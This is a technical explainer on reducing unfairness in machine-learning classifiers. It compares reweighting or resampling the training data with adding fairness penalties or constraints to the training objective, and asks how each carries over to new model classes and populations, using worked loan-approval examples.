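# Fairness built into the training objective or into the training data: which carries over to other models and new populations

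## Changing the data or changing the objective: the two approaches and what "generalise" means

Algorithmic fairness is the study of machine-learning models whose decisions affect groups of people unequally. Most of the work concerns supervised classification. A developer gathers past cases, each with features (income, occupation, years of schooling) and a label recording the outcome (whether the borrower repaid). A learning algorithm then searches for a function f that predicts the label from the features, and a lender, employer or hospital applies f to people whose outcome is not yet known. If the past cases are skewed, or include few people from one group, f may approve one group much more often than another, or be less accurate for one of them.

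A developer who wants to correct unfairness before a model is finished can change either the training data or the training objective. Changing the data means reweighting, dropping or duplicating cases, or transforming the features, and then training as usual. Changing the objective, the quantity that training minimises, means adding a term for unfairness to the term for error. Researchers usually call the first approach pre-processing and the second in-processing; plainer names are data intervention and objective intervention. The second has had more attention. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covered 341 publications, of which 212 changed the training procedure and 123 changed the data, with some doing both. Either approach can narrow a disparity on the dataset at hand, but the improvement may not survive a change of model, a fresh sample or a move to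 another population. The two approaches are vulnerable to these changes in different ways.

The groups come from a protected attribute such as sex, race or age. Deleting that column often fails to remove discrimination, because other columns carry the same information. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees on US census records to predict high income. The difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions was 16.5 percentage points with the sex column and 16.7 without it. On Dutch census data, deleting the column reduced the difference from 34.9 points to 17.9, which is still large.

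### Three criteria and their gaps

Write Ŷ = 1 for a positive prediction (approve the loan) and Y = 1 for a positive label (the borrower repaid). For two groups, A and B, the three criteria that dominate the literature each compare a rate, and the fairness gap is the difference in that rate:

- Demographic parity gap: | P(Ŷ=1 | A) − P(Ŷ=1 | B) |
- Equality of opportunity gap: | P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, B) |
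- Equalised odds gap: the larger of the equality of opportunity gap and | P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, B) |

A model meets a criterion exactly when its gap is zero. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the last two criteria, equalised odds and equality of opportunity, and raised two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, while the other two criteria always allow one.

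That argument assumes the labels are correct. One of Kamiran and Calders's motivating cases is an employment bureau whose records mark a match as successful if the company hired the applicant, in a period when companies favoured white men for senior posts. "Qualified" then means "was hired", so equality of opportunity preserves any bias in those hiring decisions. Demographic parity is appealing here because it ignores the labels, though that is a weakness in the loan case.

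Papers also differ in how they turn a criterion into a number. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the lowest group's approval rate from the highest. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compares each group's rate with the overall rate. For two groups of equal size with approval rates of 50% and 30%, the first method gives a gap of 20 percentage points and the second gives 10, so gaps from different papers are not always comparable.

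### Changing the objective

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, picks the f that minimises average loss on the training data:

L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong one prediction is. Every person counts equally, so a group with few members contributes little to the sum. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, give the two standard ways to bring fairness in. The penalised form minimises

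L(f) + λR(f)

where R(f) measures unfairness and λ ≥ 0 sets its price in units of loss. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. The constrained form minimises L(f) subject to gap(f) ≤ τ, where τ is the largest gap the developer will tolerate.

Suppose 1,000 people applied for loans: 600 in group A, of whom 300 repaid, and 400 in group B, of whom 100 repaid. A classifier that reproduces every label makes no errors and has a demographic parity gap of 25 percentage points. Closing the gap with the fewest errors means approving 100 more people in group B, all of whom defaulted, for an error rate of 10%. If L is the error rate and R is the gap, closing the gap adds 0.10 to the objective and subtracts 0.25λ. The best classifier therefore closes the gap completely when λ exceeds 0.4 and leaves all 25 points in place when λ is smaller. A constraint with τ = 0.05 gives an intermediate result, with 80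 extra approvals, an error rate of 8% and a gap of 5 points.

The all-or-nothing jump occurs because error and gap trade off along a straight line, as Kamiran and Calders proved for adjustments to a classifier's yes-or-no output. Models that output a score are less prone to this, since the developer can change the borderline cases first, so the first reductions in the gap add little error. Still, a lender or regulator can interpret τ directly because it is in percentage points, while a given λ is hard to interpret until someone has trained the model and checked the result.

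In practice, R(f) is usually a relaxation of the gap, meaning a smooth or convex substitute. The gap itself counts yes-or-no decisions, so it stays flat and then jumps as the model's parameters change, which leaves a gradient-based optimiser no slope to follow. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) describes one early relaxation, the covariance between the protected attribute and each person's signed distance from the decision boundary. Developers can also train the classifier against an adversary, a second model that predicts the protected attribute from the classifier's predictions. If the best possible adversary does no better than chance, the predictions are independent of group. Whang and colleagues warn that this training does not always converge.

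### Changing the data

The best-known data intervention is reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders brought together with several relatives in the same 2011 paper. Each person with group a and label y gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of people who would have that combination if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. For the 1,000 applicants, P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.4, and the overall repayment rate is 0.4.

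| Group and label | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 300 | 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 240 |
| A, defaulted | 300 | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1.2 | 360 |
| B, repaid | 100 | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6 | 160 |
| B, defaulted | 300 | 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 240 |

The weighted repayment rate is now 40% in both groups (240/600 in group A and 160/400 in group B). The group sizes and the overall rate are unchanged. Training then proceeds as usual, except that each person's loss is multiplied by their weight, so a mistake about a group B repayer adds twice as much to the total loss as the same mistake about a group A repayer.

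The formula doesn't refer to a model, so a developer can compute the four weights from a table of counts and use them with any learner that accepts weights. However, the formula makes the *labels* independent of group, and the developer can only hope that the predictions will be too. It also targets demographic parity, even if the developer wants to meet a different criterion. When Roh and colleagues trained logistic regression on the Adult census data in 2020, reweighing cut the demographic parity gap from 0.125 to 0.052 but raised the equality of opportunity gap from 0.054 to 0.134. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, it lowered both. Reweighing also favoured parity when Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained classifiers in 2026 on synthetic records generated with privacy-protecting noise. They found it stable, especially on parity-type measures, though it often reduced accuracy.

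Resampling can replace weighting for learners that cannot take weights. The weighted counts in the table become target sizes, so the resampled data contains 160 group B repayers, drawn with repeats from the 100 available, and only 240 of the 300 group A repayers. Uniform sampling picks at random within each cell. Preferential sampling first trains a model to rank people by their chance of a positive label, then duplicates or drops those nearest the decision boundary, on the theory that past discrimination mostly affected borderline cases. Massaging, a blunter method, changes labels. It would relabel the 60 most promising group B defaulters as repayers and the 60 weakest group A repayers as defaulters, which again gives a 40% repayment rate in each group.

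Other data interventions leave the labels alone and rewrite the features. Learned fair representations, or LFR, is the method of Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. It replaces each person's record with a set of probabilities of belonging to K prototypes, which are points in the feature space, with nearer prototypes getting higher probability. Training places the prototypes by minimising a weighted sum of three terms:

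- the difference between the two groups' average probability for each prototype, summed over prototypes;
- the squared error in rebuilding the original features from the prototypes;
- the error in predicting the label from the prototypes.

The first term removes information about group membership, and the second keeps the rest. The mapping also applies to people outside the training set. Zemel and colleagues imagined an impartial party building the representation and giving it to vendors, who could then train any classifier on it.

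The correlation remover in Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, is simpler. It fits a linear regression of each non-protected feature on the protected attribute and keeps the residual, the part the regression does not explain. A setting called alpha controls how much correlation is removed, from 0 (no change) to 1 (all of it). This data intervention runs with any model class, but the toolkit's guide, *Preprocessing*, recommends it mainly for linear and generalised linear models and warns that non-linear dependence can remain. For example, if two groups have the same average income but one has a wider spread, the correlation is already zero and the remover leaves income unchanged. A decision tree can still separate the groups fairly well by splitting off both the very low and the very high incomes.

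### Post-processing, the third option

A developer can also leave both the data and the training alone and adjust the finished model's outputs, which is called post-processing. In the standard method, from Hardt and colleagues, the model gives each person a score and the developer sets a separate approval threshold for each group. For equality of opportunity, the developer chooses a true positive rate, say 80%, and finds the threshold in each group that approves 80% of the people who repaid. Equalised odds also requires matching false positive rates, which may mean randomising some decisions near the threshold. If the model outputs only yes or no, the developer instead sets four approval probabilities, one for each combination of group and output, using a small linear program to find the values that meet the criterion with the lowest expected loss.

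Setting group thresholds requires only scores, labels and group membership for a sample of people, with no access to the training process. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates them because they work on any classifier already in production. Applying them requires each person's group when the decision is made, which a lender may not have or may not be allowed to use.

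Group-specific thresholds have also long been a natural benchmark for the other two approaches. Kamiran and Calders worked out the best trade-off such thresholds could achieve and treated it as an upper bound for their own methods, which use the protected attribute in training but not afterwards. If a more complex intervention cannot match two thresholds on an ordinary model, its only advantage is that the developer need not ask people their group when using the model.

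### Where the border blurs

Data and objective interventions overlap mathematically. Reweighing multiplies terms in the loss, so it changes what training minimises; Kamiran and Calders called it a case of cost-sensitive learning. A change to the objective can also amount to reweighting the data. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty of λ times the difference between each subgroup's average loss and the average loss for everyone with the same label, and shows that with two groups this is equivalent to reweighting. Ordinary training weights each subgroup's average loss by its share of the data. The penalty raises that weight by λ where the model does worse than average for that label and lowers it by λ where the model does better.

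Suppose we apply this to the 1,000 applicants with λ = 0.06, and the model leans towards approving group A, so that it has a higher loss on group B's repayers than on group A's, and a higher loss on group A's defaulters than on group B's. The shares for repayers become 0.24 in group A and 0.16 in group B, and for defaulters 0.36 and 0.24. These are the weighted counts in the reweighing table divided by 1,000, so at that point the penalty and reweighing are equivalent. If the model changes so that its loss on group B's repayers drops below its loss on group A's, the penalty shifts weight back to group A's repayers, while reweighing keeps its original weights.

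Several methods fall between these two approaches. FairBatch changes the make-up of the small batches of examples on which a model, such as a neural network, trains. For equality of opportunity, one number sets the shares of each batch drawn from group A's positives and group B's positives. The algorithm repeatedly compares the model's loss on the two and adjusts the number slightly to draw more from the group with the higher loss. Drawing an example more often has the same average effect as giving it more weight, so the procedure minimises a reweighted loss whose weights change during training. On COMPAS, Roh and colleagues reported an equality of opportunity gap of 0.022, against 0.137 for fixed reweighing and 0.239 for ordinary training, with the same accuracy as ordinary training.

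*FORML* (Yan, Seto and Apostoloff, 2022) learns a separate weight for every training example. At each step it makes a trial update of the model, measures the trial model's unfairness on a held-out set, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and redoes the update with the new weights. *FairGrad* (2022) also revises its weights during training, based on the fairness level on the current batch.

Researchers classify these methods inconsistently. Roh and colleagues present FairBatch as requiring no change to data preprocessing or model training. A year later Whang and colleagues, who include two of the FairBatch authors, listed it under in-processing. Yan and colleagues begin from a constrained objective, say they do no pre-processing, and call the result data-centric. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) puts fair representation learning under pre-processing, whereas Zemel and colleagues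 thought their own such method, LFR, was closer to a regulariser (a penalty).

A workable rule is that a method is effectively an objective intervention if its weights change in response to the model during training, as in FairBatch, FORML and FairGrad, and a data intervention if the developer fixes them beforehand. At least one method is hard to classify this way. Saini and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that proposes sets of weights, trains a model with each, scores the results for accuracy and fairness, and breeds the best sets. The final training run uses fixed weights, so this counts as a data intervention, but the search tailored those weights to one learner and there is no reason to expect them to suit another.

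### Four senses of "generalise"

Claims that one approach generalises better than the other are hard to assess without knowing what changes between the setting where the method worked and the setting where it has to work again. At least four things can change, and a method that handles one change may not handle the others.

The model class may change, as when a bank replaces logistic regression with a tree ensemble. In principle, this favours data interventions. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, report the common argument that pre-processing is the most flexible stage because it requires no assumptions about the model that follows, while in-processing requires an objective that the developer can access and modify. The reductions method, which turns a fairness constraint into a series of weighted classification problems, loosens that requirement. But a method that can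 be run on a new model may not bring the same benefit there. Kamiran and Calders found that their methods worked better with unstable learners, whose output shifts a lot with small changes in the data. They tested this by massaging the census data and then training nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a person by a vote of the k most similar cases. As k went from 1 to 19 and the classifier grew more stable, accuracy and the remaining discrimination both rose, even though the massaged data was the same.

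In a second sense, "generalise" means that fairness carries over from the relaxation to the true gap. Training may drive R(f) to zero while the rate that the developer cares about stays unequal. Both approaches have this problem, though it is usually attributed to objective interventions because only they have an explicit R(f). Data interventions use equal weighted label rates as a stand-in for equal prediction rates. Whang and colleagues say the main drawback of working on the data alone is that it is hard to be sure the model's fairness improves.

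"Generalise" also has an ordinary statistical meaning, which is that a result on the training data holds on test data drawn from the same population. A measured fairness gap is an estimate, and its precision is limited by the smallest combination of group and outcome used to calculate it. With 100 repayers in group B and 300 in group A, and a true positive rate near 80% in both, chance alone gives the measured equality of opportunity gap a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a training gap of zero is a poor guide to whether the test gap will be 2 points or 8. Over-parameterised models have enough capacity to fit every training label, and a model with no training errors has no equalised odds gap on the training data for a penalty to reduce. Data interventions can also fail to carry over to test data. Zemel and colleagues observed in 2013 that methods which repair the training labels simply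 assume the equality will hold on the test set.

Finally, the population may change, which statisticians call distribution shift. Suppose a model approves 60% of homeowners and 20% of renters, whatever their group. In a town where half of each group owns a home, both groups have an approval rate of 40% and the demographic parity gap is zero. In a town where 75% of group A and 25% of group B are homeowners, the rates are 50% and 30%, so the gap is 20 points even though the same model treats any given applicant the same way. Neither a penalty nor a set of weights computed in the first town contains any information about the second. FORML is a partial exception because its held-out set is supposed to represent the population in which the developer wants fairness, but this only helps a developer who already has labelled data from that population.

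## Which model classes can be trained with a fairness objective

A fairness method can carry over to a new model class only if the new learner can run it. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard information sheet for such methods. It distinguishes two meanings of "compatible", that a method runs on a given model and that it has also been shown to perform acceptably there. Toolkit documentation often leaves readers to infer even whether a method runs on a given model. Depending on the method, a learner may need a convex loss, gradients, an editable split rule, or only an input for weights on training examples.

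### Linear and kernel models

The covariance relaxation comes from Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*. Let z be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and let d(x) be a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the approval side. Training minimises the usual loss subject to

−c ≤ (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c

where z̄ is the average of z and c is a tolerance. With two groups, the middle expression equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' average distances, where p is group A's share of the data. For the 1,000 loan applicants used earlier, 600 of them in group A, that factor is 0.24. So the constraint limits the difference in average distance as a stand-in for the difference in approval rates.

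For a linear classifier, Zafar and colleagues compute d(x) as a weighted sum of the features, so the covariance is linear in the weights. Constraining it in logistic regression or in a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, leaves a convex problem that standard solvers can solve to the optimum. The constraint can also be added to a kernel SVM, which produces a curved boundary by comparing pairs of examples through a similarity function. The protected attribute appears only in the constraint, so the lender does not need to ask for it after training. A second version minimises the covariance while keeping the loss within a chosen percentage of what ordinary training achieves.

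Even with a linear model, the fairness constraint isn't convex for every criterion. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the covariance approach gives a convex constraint for demographic parity but a non-convex one for equality of opportunity, which requires a specialised solver.

*Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) keeps the equality of opportunity constraint convex by comparing the groups' average scores among people with positive labels, such as borrowers who repaid. Let u be the average feature vector of group A's borrowers who repaid minus that of group B's. For a linear model with weights w, the average scores are equal when w·u = 0.

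Suppose the lender uses two features, income in thousands of dollars and years in the current job, and group A's repayers average 10 more on the first and 2 more on the second. The condition is then 10w₁ + 2w₂ = 0, so w₁ = −0.2w₂, and the score becomes w₂ × (years − 0.2 × income). The developer can replace both columns with the single feature "years − 0.2 × income", on which the two groups' repayers have the same average, and then train as usual. This is why Donini and colleagues observe that their constraint becomes a simple preprocessing step for linear models. Changing the data in this way gives the same result as constraining the training objective. With only two features, however, income has to count against applicants if years in the job count in their favour.

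For kernel methods, the condition has the same form in the kernel's feature space, and a developer can add it to the training problem there. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) ran the method on SVMs with both linear and non-linear kernels. Here too, a developer can change the data instead of the objective. *Oblivious Data for Fairness with Kernels* (2020) constructs new features that depend less on the protected attribute, and shows that in the full population an SVM trained on them automatically satisfies an average-score constraint.

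### Trees and boosting

Decision tree training picks one split at a time, usually the one that gives the most information about the label, and doesn't optimize the whole tree at once. A tree also has no weight vector to constrain, so the natural place for a fairness objective is the split rule. A developer can score each candidate split by the information it gives about the label minus the information it gives about the group.

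Suppose a feature perfectly separates the 600 applicants in group A from the 400 in group B. Splitting on it gives about 0.05 bits of information about repayment and 0.97 bits about group, so the split scores strongly negative and training chooses a different split. To use such a rule, the developer has to change the code that chooses splits, which in popular libraries usually means modifying the library.

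Boosted trees are easier to adapt. Gradient boosting builds a model as a sum of small regression trees and fits each new tree to the gradient of the loss with respect to the current predictions. A fairness term therefore only has to be differentiable with respect to the predictions, even though the trees themselves are not differentiable. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) uses this to train boosted trees under fairness constraints.

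They first replace each yes-or-no count with a smooth proxy. A false negative normally counts as 1 when a repayer's score f falls below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The proxy is log(1 + e^(−f)) for repayers and zero for everyone else. Each round of boosting then has two steps:

- In the descent step, the algorithm fits the next tree to the negative gradient of the loss plus Σ λ_b c̃_b. Here c̃_b is the amount by which the highest group's average proxy exceeds group b's, and λ_b is a multiplier that prices the excess.
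- In the ascent step, the algorithm raises or lowers each λ_b in proportion to the real constraint violation, counted from yes-or-no decisions, and never lets it fall below zero.

The proxies thus determine the direction in which the trees move, while the real gap determines how much pressure the constraint exerts.

With equality of opportunity, the first step is closely related to reweighting. For a repayer, the proxy has the same gradient as the ordinary log loss, σ(f) − 1, where σ converts a score f into a probability. Adding the constraint therefore multiplies the usual gradient by a number above 1 for repayers in the group with the higher proxy and by a number below 1 for repayers in the other group. If the constraint's multiplier grows large enough, the number for the other group becomes negative and the new tree lowers those repayers' scores, which fixed positive weights could never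 do.

The theoretical guarantee applies to a classifier that uses the model from a randomly chosen boosting round. This takes almost no extra storage, since a boosted model already contains all its earlier versions. In practice, the final version alone often performs about as well. On a US census income task, training 100 models took 4.6 hours with the boosting library LightGBM and 9.9 hours with FairGBM, Cruz and colleagues' modified version of it.

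Other fair boosting methods have narrower uses. AdaFair works with AdaBoost, an older boosting algorithm that reweights examples between rounds, and supports only equalised odds. Cruz and colleagues point out that AdaFair relies on heuristics and has no theoretical guarantees.

### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is already non-convex in its weights, so a fairness term added to it need not be convex. The term only has to be differentiable, because automatic differentiation supplies the gradient. Padh and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with tanh(k · max(0, f)). As the constant k grows, this function approaches a step, but its gradient becomes less useful. At each update, their algorithm looks for one direction that reduces the prediction loss and all the fairness losses together, so a developer can combine several fairness criteria and several protected attributes. They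 call the method model-agnostic, as long as the model supports gradient-based optimisation. This includes logistic regression and neural networks but excludes random forests.

*fairret* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) provides fairness penalties as ready-made components for PyTorch, a neural-network library. It covers any criterion that compares linear-fractional statistics, which are ratios whose numerator and denominator are both linear in the model's outputs. The true positive rate has this form, and its denominator is the number of positives. Precision, the share of approved people who repay, also has this form, but its denominator depends on the model's own decisions, which is why the reductions method, discussed below, cannot handle it.

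Neural networks usually train on small batches, but each batch must include enough people from each relevant group to estimate the rate used in the penalty. In a batch of 64 drawn from the 1,000 applicants, only about six would be group B repayers. If their true positive rate is 80%, the batch estimate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

Adversarial debiasing replaces the explicit penalty with a second network. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), a predictor with weights W has loss L_P, and the adversary, which guesses people's group, has weights U and loss L_A. The two-player objective is

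min over W, max over U: L_P(W) − α L_A(W, U)

where α sets the importance of defeating the adversary. For demographic parity the adversary receives only the prediction. For equalised odds it also receives the true label, so that it gains nothing from differences between groups that the label explains.

The published update adds a correction to this objective. Write g for the gradient of L_P with respect to W, and h for the gradient of L_A with respect to W. Training moves W in the direction opposite to

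g − proj_h(g) − αh

where proj_h(g) is the part of g that lies along h. Take g = (1, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the middle term the expression is (0.5, 1), and moving in the opposite direction reduces the adversary's loss, so the predictor ends up helping the adversary. With the middle term it is (−0.5, 1), and the same step increases the adversary's loss while still reducing the predictor's loss along the second coordinate.

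These adversarial methods require a gradient that runs from the adversary's loss, through the prediction, to the predictor's weights. Boosting needs gradients only as far as the prediction, so it can use part of the same approach. Cruz and colleagues cite an earlier adversarial method for boosted trees.

### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, leave the learner's internals alone. Their algorithm treats it as a black box that takes weighted examples and returns a classifier, and calls it repeatedly:

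1. Write the fairness criterion as inequalities that are linear in the classifier's average predictions. Demographic parity with two groups gives four of them, since each group's approval rate may lie at most ε above the overall rate and at most ε below it.
2. Attach a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 to each inequality and form the Lagrangian L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σₖ λₖ(γₖ(Q) − εₖ). Q is a random mixture of classifiers, and γₖ(Q) is the left-hand side of inequality k.
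3. Treat the Lagrangian as a game in which one player chooses classifiers to lower it and the other chooses multipliers to raise it. After each classifier hₜ, update θₖ ← θₖ + η(γₖ(hₜ) − εₖ) and set λₖ = B · exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)). An inequality that hₜ violated gets a larger share of the total budget B.
4. Use the new multipliers to compute the cost of approving and the cost of rejecting each person. Label the person with the cheaper decision, weight them by the difference between the two costs, and train the base learner on the result.
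5. Stop when neither player could gain more than a small tolerance ν by switching. The output is the average of all the classifiers so far, and to decide a case the system picks one of them at random.

In step 4, the method starts to resemble a data intervention. In the loan example, suppose the multipliers amount to a penalty λ on the gap in approval rates, and group A has the higher rate. Approving someone in group A then adds λ/0.6 to the loss, and approving someone in group B subtracts λ/0.4. A wrong decision adds 1 as usual. The table compares the resulting weights and labels with the fixed weights from reweighing.

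| Group and true label | Reweighing | Reductions, λ = 0.12 | Reductions, λ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 0.8, approve | 0.8, approve | 0.2, approve |
| A, defaulted | 1.2, reject | 1.2, reject | 1.8, reject |
| B, repaid | 1.6, approve | 1.3, approve | 2.2, approve |
| B, defaulted | 0.8, reject | 0.7, reject | 0.2, approve |

At the lower penalty the algorithm only reweights, and it gives group A exactly the weights that reweighing does. At the higher penalty it also relabels group B's defaulters as people to approve, much as massaging would, but gives them little weight. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method can also reproduce Kamiran and Calders' weights exactly, through the misclassification costs it uses for equalised odds. The method can adjust these costs separately for each combination of group and label, as long as the adjustments balance across groups within each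 label. In the example, reweighing subtracts 0.2 from the weight of each of the 300 repayers in group A and adds 0.6 to the weight of each of the 100 in group B, so the repayers' total weight stays the same.

The example also shows why the output is a mixture of classifiers. The tipping point is λ = 0.4, as with the penalty earlier. Below it, a learner flexible enough to reproduce any labels keeps group A's 25-point lead in approval rate. Just above it, the learner approves everyone in group B, which puts group B 50 points ahead. No single value of λ gives parity, but using the first classifier two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time gives both groups an approval rate of 50%, with an error rate of 10%. The drawback is that a group B defaulter's approval depends on a random draw, which a lender may find hard to explain to the applicant.

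Agarwal and colleagues offer a grid search for developers who want one fixed classifier. The search trains a classifier for each of a range of multipliers, and the developer chooses among them. This is manageable with two groups, but with four the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider computationally prohibitive.

The reductions method counts as an objective intervention because it adjusts the weights on the training examples in response to the model during training. It can be used with different model classes because it controls the learner only through weights and labels. The procedure carries over to a new model, but the weights from one run do not, because they were set in response to one learner's mistakes. A bank that switches from logistic regression to boosted trees therefore has to run the whole algorithm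 again.

According to Fairlearn's *Reductions*, a guide to the toolkit's implementation, the base learner needs only functions for fitting and predicting, and the fitting function must accept sample weights. It doesn't need information about the groups or the fairness criterion, and the finished model doesn't need the protected attribute. If a learner doesn't accept weights, a developer could instead draw examples in proportion to their weights, which adds some sampling noise. *Fair Regression* (2019) extends the approach to models that predict a number, where the base learner can even be an ordinary least-squares method.

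The fairness inequalities must condition on events that don't depend on the classifier, such as "this person repaid". That rules out calibration and equal precision, which condition on what the classifier predicted. The output is limited to a yes-or-no decision with no underlying score.

Cruz and colleagues ran into the second limit with a bank's account-opening data, in which about 1% of applications were fraudulent and the bank would not tolerate blocking more than 5% of legitimate customers. The mixture could use boosted trees as its base learner, but it produced no score to threshold, so they could not hold it to that ceiling and left it out of the comparison.

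The reductions method is also slow. For demographic parity, the proven worst case is 16B² ln(2G + 1)/ν² rounds for G groups, which is about a million for two groups with B = 10 and ν = 0.05. Cruz and colleagues used only ten rounds per run. Even so, on the census task where 100 LightGBM models took 4.6 hours to train, the same number of fits inside the reductions method took 99.4 hours and produced only ten finished classifiers. The guarantee also assumes that the base learner finds the best weighted classifier in its class every time, whereas tree ensembles and neural networks only approximate it.

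### More than two outcomes

Fairlearn's guide lists no multi-class support for the reductions method. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the method to multi-class problems. If the lender sorts applicants into "reject", "refer" and "approve", the paper's version of demographic parity requires each outcome to be equally common in every group, so nobody has to decide which one is favourable. With two groups, this gives four inequalities per outcome, or 12 in all.

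In each round, the algorithm gives every training example a score for each class, based on the example's true label and the current fairness multipliers. It relabels the example with the highest-scoring class, if that score is positive, and uses the largest absolute score as the example's weight. It can enforce demographic parity and equalised odds at the same time. The convergence proof holds even if the base learner only comes close to the best classifier, with the learner's shortfall added to the error bound.

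The evaluation used ten-fold cross-validation on seven multi-class datasets of 1,473 to 20,427 rows and three standard binary datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit). Six of the multi-class datasets concern people or communities: contraceptive choice, crime rates, drug use, law school admission, obesity and Parkinson's disease. The seventh covers wine quality, with wine type as the protected attribute, so it tests the algorithm but not fairness to people. The baselines were ordinary logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost (another boosting library), the original two-class reductions method, a post-processing method called Blackbox, and DEMV, a data intervention that extends Kamiran and Calders's sampling to several classes.

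With logistic regression, at least one version of the new algorithm beat the unmodified model on both fairness and predictive performance in 90.5% of the multi-class comparisons. At least one version beat DEMV on both measures less often, in two-thirds of cases, and DEMV had a better combined score than two of the three versions.

The ranking depended on the learner. DEMV performed best with random forests, but all three versions of the objective intervention beat it with XGBoost. Boubekraoui and colleagues suggest that XGBoost's gradient-driven updates pass on the fairness signal smoothly, whereas a random forest's discrete choices turn it into noise, but they did not test this explanation. The algorithm ran on all three learners without modification, but its advantage over a data intervention did not hold across them.

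### What data interventions require

Reweighing also needs a learner that accepts sample weights, as Defrance and colleagues point out. The reductions method has the same technical requirement, but reweighing trains the model only once. Resampling and massaging produce an ordinary dataset and need no special support from the learner, so they work even with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which minimise no loss to which a developer could add a penalty. The preliminary model that ranks people for massaging and preferential sampling can belong to a different class from the final model.

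Some data interventions, unlike most objective interventions, need the protected attribute when the model is used. The correlation remover must make the same group-based subtraction from a new applicant's features, so the lender has to know the applicant's group.

Correlation tuning, from *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025), has a similar requirement for a different reason. It changes the recorded group of some people in the advantaged group who have favourable labels, until group and label are uncorrelated. Among the 1,000 applicants, that means recording 100 of group A's 300 repayers as members of group B, so that each recorded group has 200 repayers and 300 defaulters. The labels and other features stay the same, so the method can work only if the model takes group as an input, and the lender must then supply it for every decision.

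### Are objective interventions tied to one model class?

Xiao and colleagues describe data interventions as model-agnostic and objective interventions as closely linked to model architectures. Cruz and colleagues likewise say the main shortcoming of objective interventions is that they work with only some models. This was true of the early methods. Among the predecessors that Zafar and colleagues compared with their own approach, one objective method worked only with naive Bayes, another only with logistic regression and a third only with a particular loss function. Many later methods are still designed for a particular model class, as FairGBM is for gradient boosting.

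However, the claim has been wrong about objective interventions in general since 2018. The reductions method works with any learner that accepts sample weights, the same requirement as reweighing, and researchers have used it with logistic regression, random forests and two boosting libraries. In practice, the two approaches differ in the need to retrain. An objective intervention requires repeated access to the learner or control over its training, whereas a fixed data intervention can come from someone who never works with the final model.

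The provider of a tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, trains a neural network once on many synthetic tables. The user then supplies labelled examples and the cases to predict, and the model returns predictions without changing its parameters. The user therefore has no training loop in which to add a penalty or an adversary, and reweighing works only if the model accepts weights. Resampling, massaging and changing the features remain possible because they only alter the examples that the user supplies.

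In principle, the reductions method could also run by giving the model a new resampled and relabelled set of examples in each round. Its guarantee would then depend on the model's predictions being close to those of the best weighted classifier for that set, and the procedure does not ensure that they are. A developer who has the parameters can instead fine-tune the model with a differentiable penalty, as with any other neural network.

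The table sets out the requirements of each method. "At use" means that the lender must know an applicant's group to make a decision.

| Method | Compatible learners | Protected attribute in training | Protected attribute at use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance constraint | Linear and kernel classifiers with a convex loss | Yes | No | One constrained fit per tolerance |
| Equal average scores, from Donini and colleagues | Linear and kernel models | Yes | No | One fit; for linear models, an ordinary fit on changed features |
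| Fairness-aware splits | Trees with an editable split rule | Yes | No | One fit, plus changes to the library |
| FairGBM | Gradient boosting | Yes | No | About 2.1 times plain LightGBM |
| Differentiable penalties | Models trained by gradients | Yes | No | One training run per penalty strength |
| Adversarial debiasing | Models trained by gradients | Yes | No | A second network; training may not converge |
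| Reductions method | Any learner that accepts weights | Yes | No | One refit per round; about 21.7 times plain LightGBM |
| Generalised Exponentiated Gradient | Any learner that accepts weights, including multi-class | Yes | No | One refit per round |
| Reweighing | Any learner that accepts weights | Yes | No | One fit |
| Resampling and massaging | Any | Yes | No | One fit, plus a ranking model for some versions |
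| Correlation remover | Any, but best suited to linear models | Yes | Yes | One regression per feature, then one fit |
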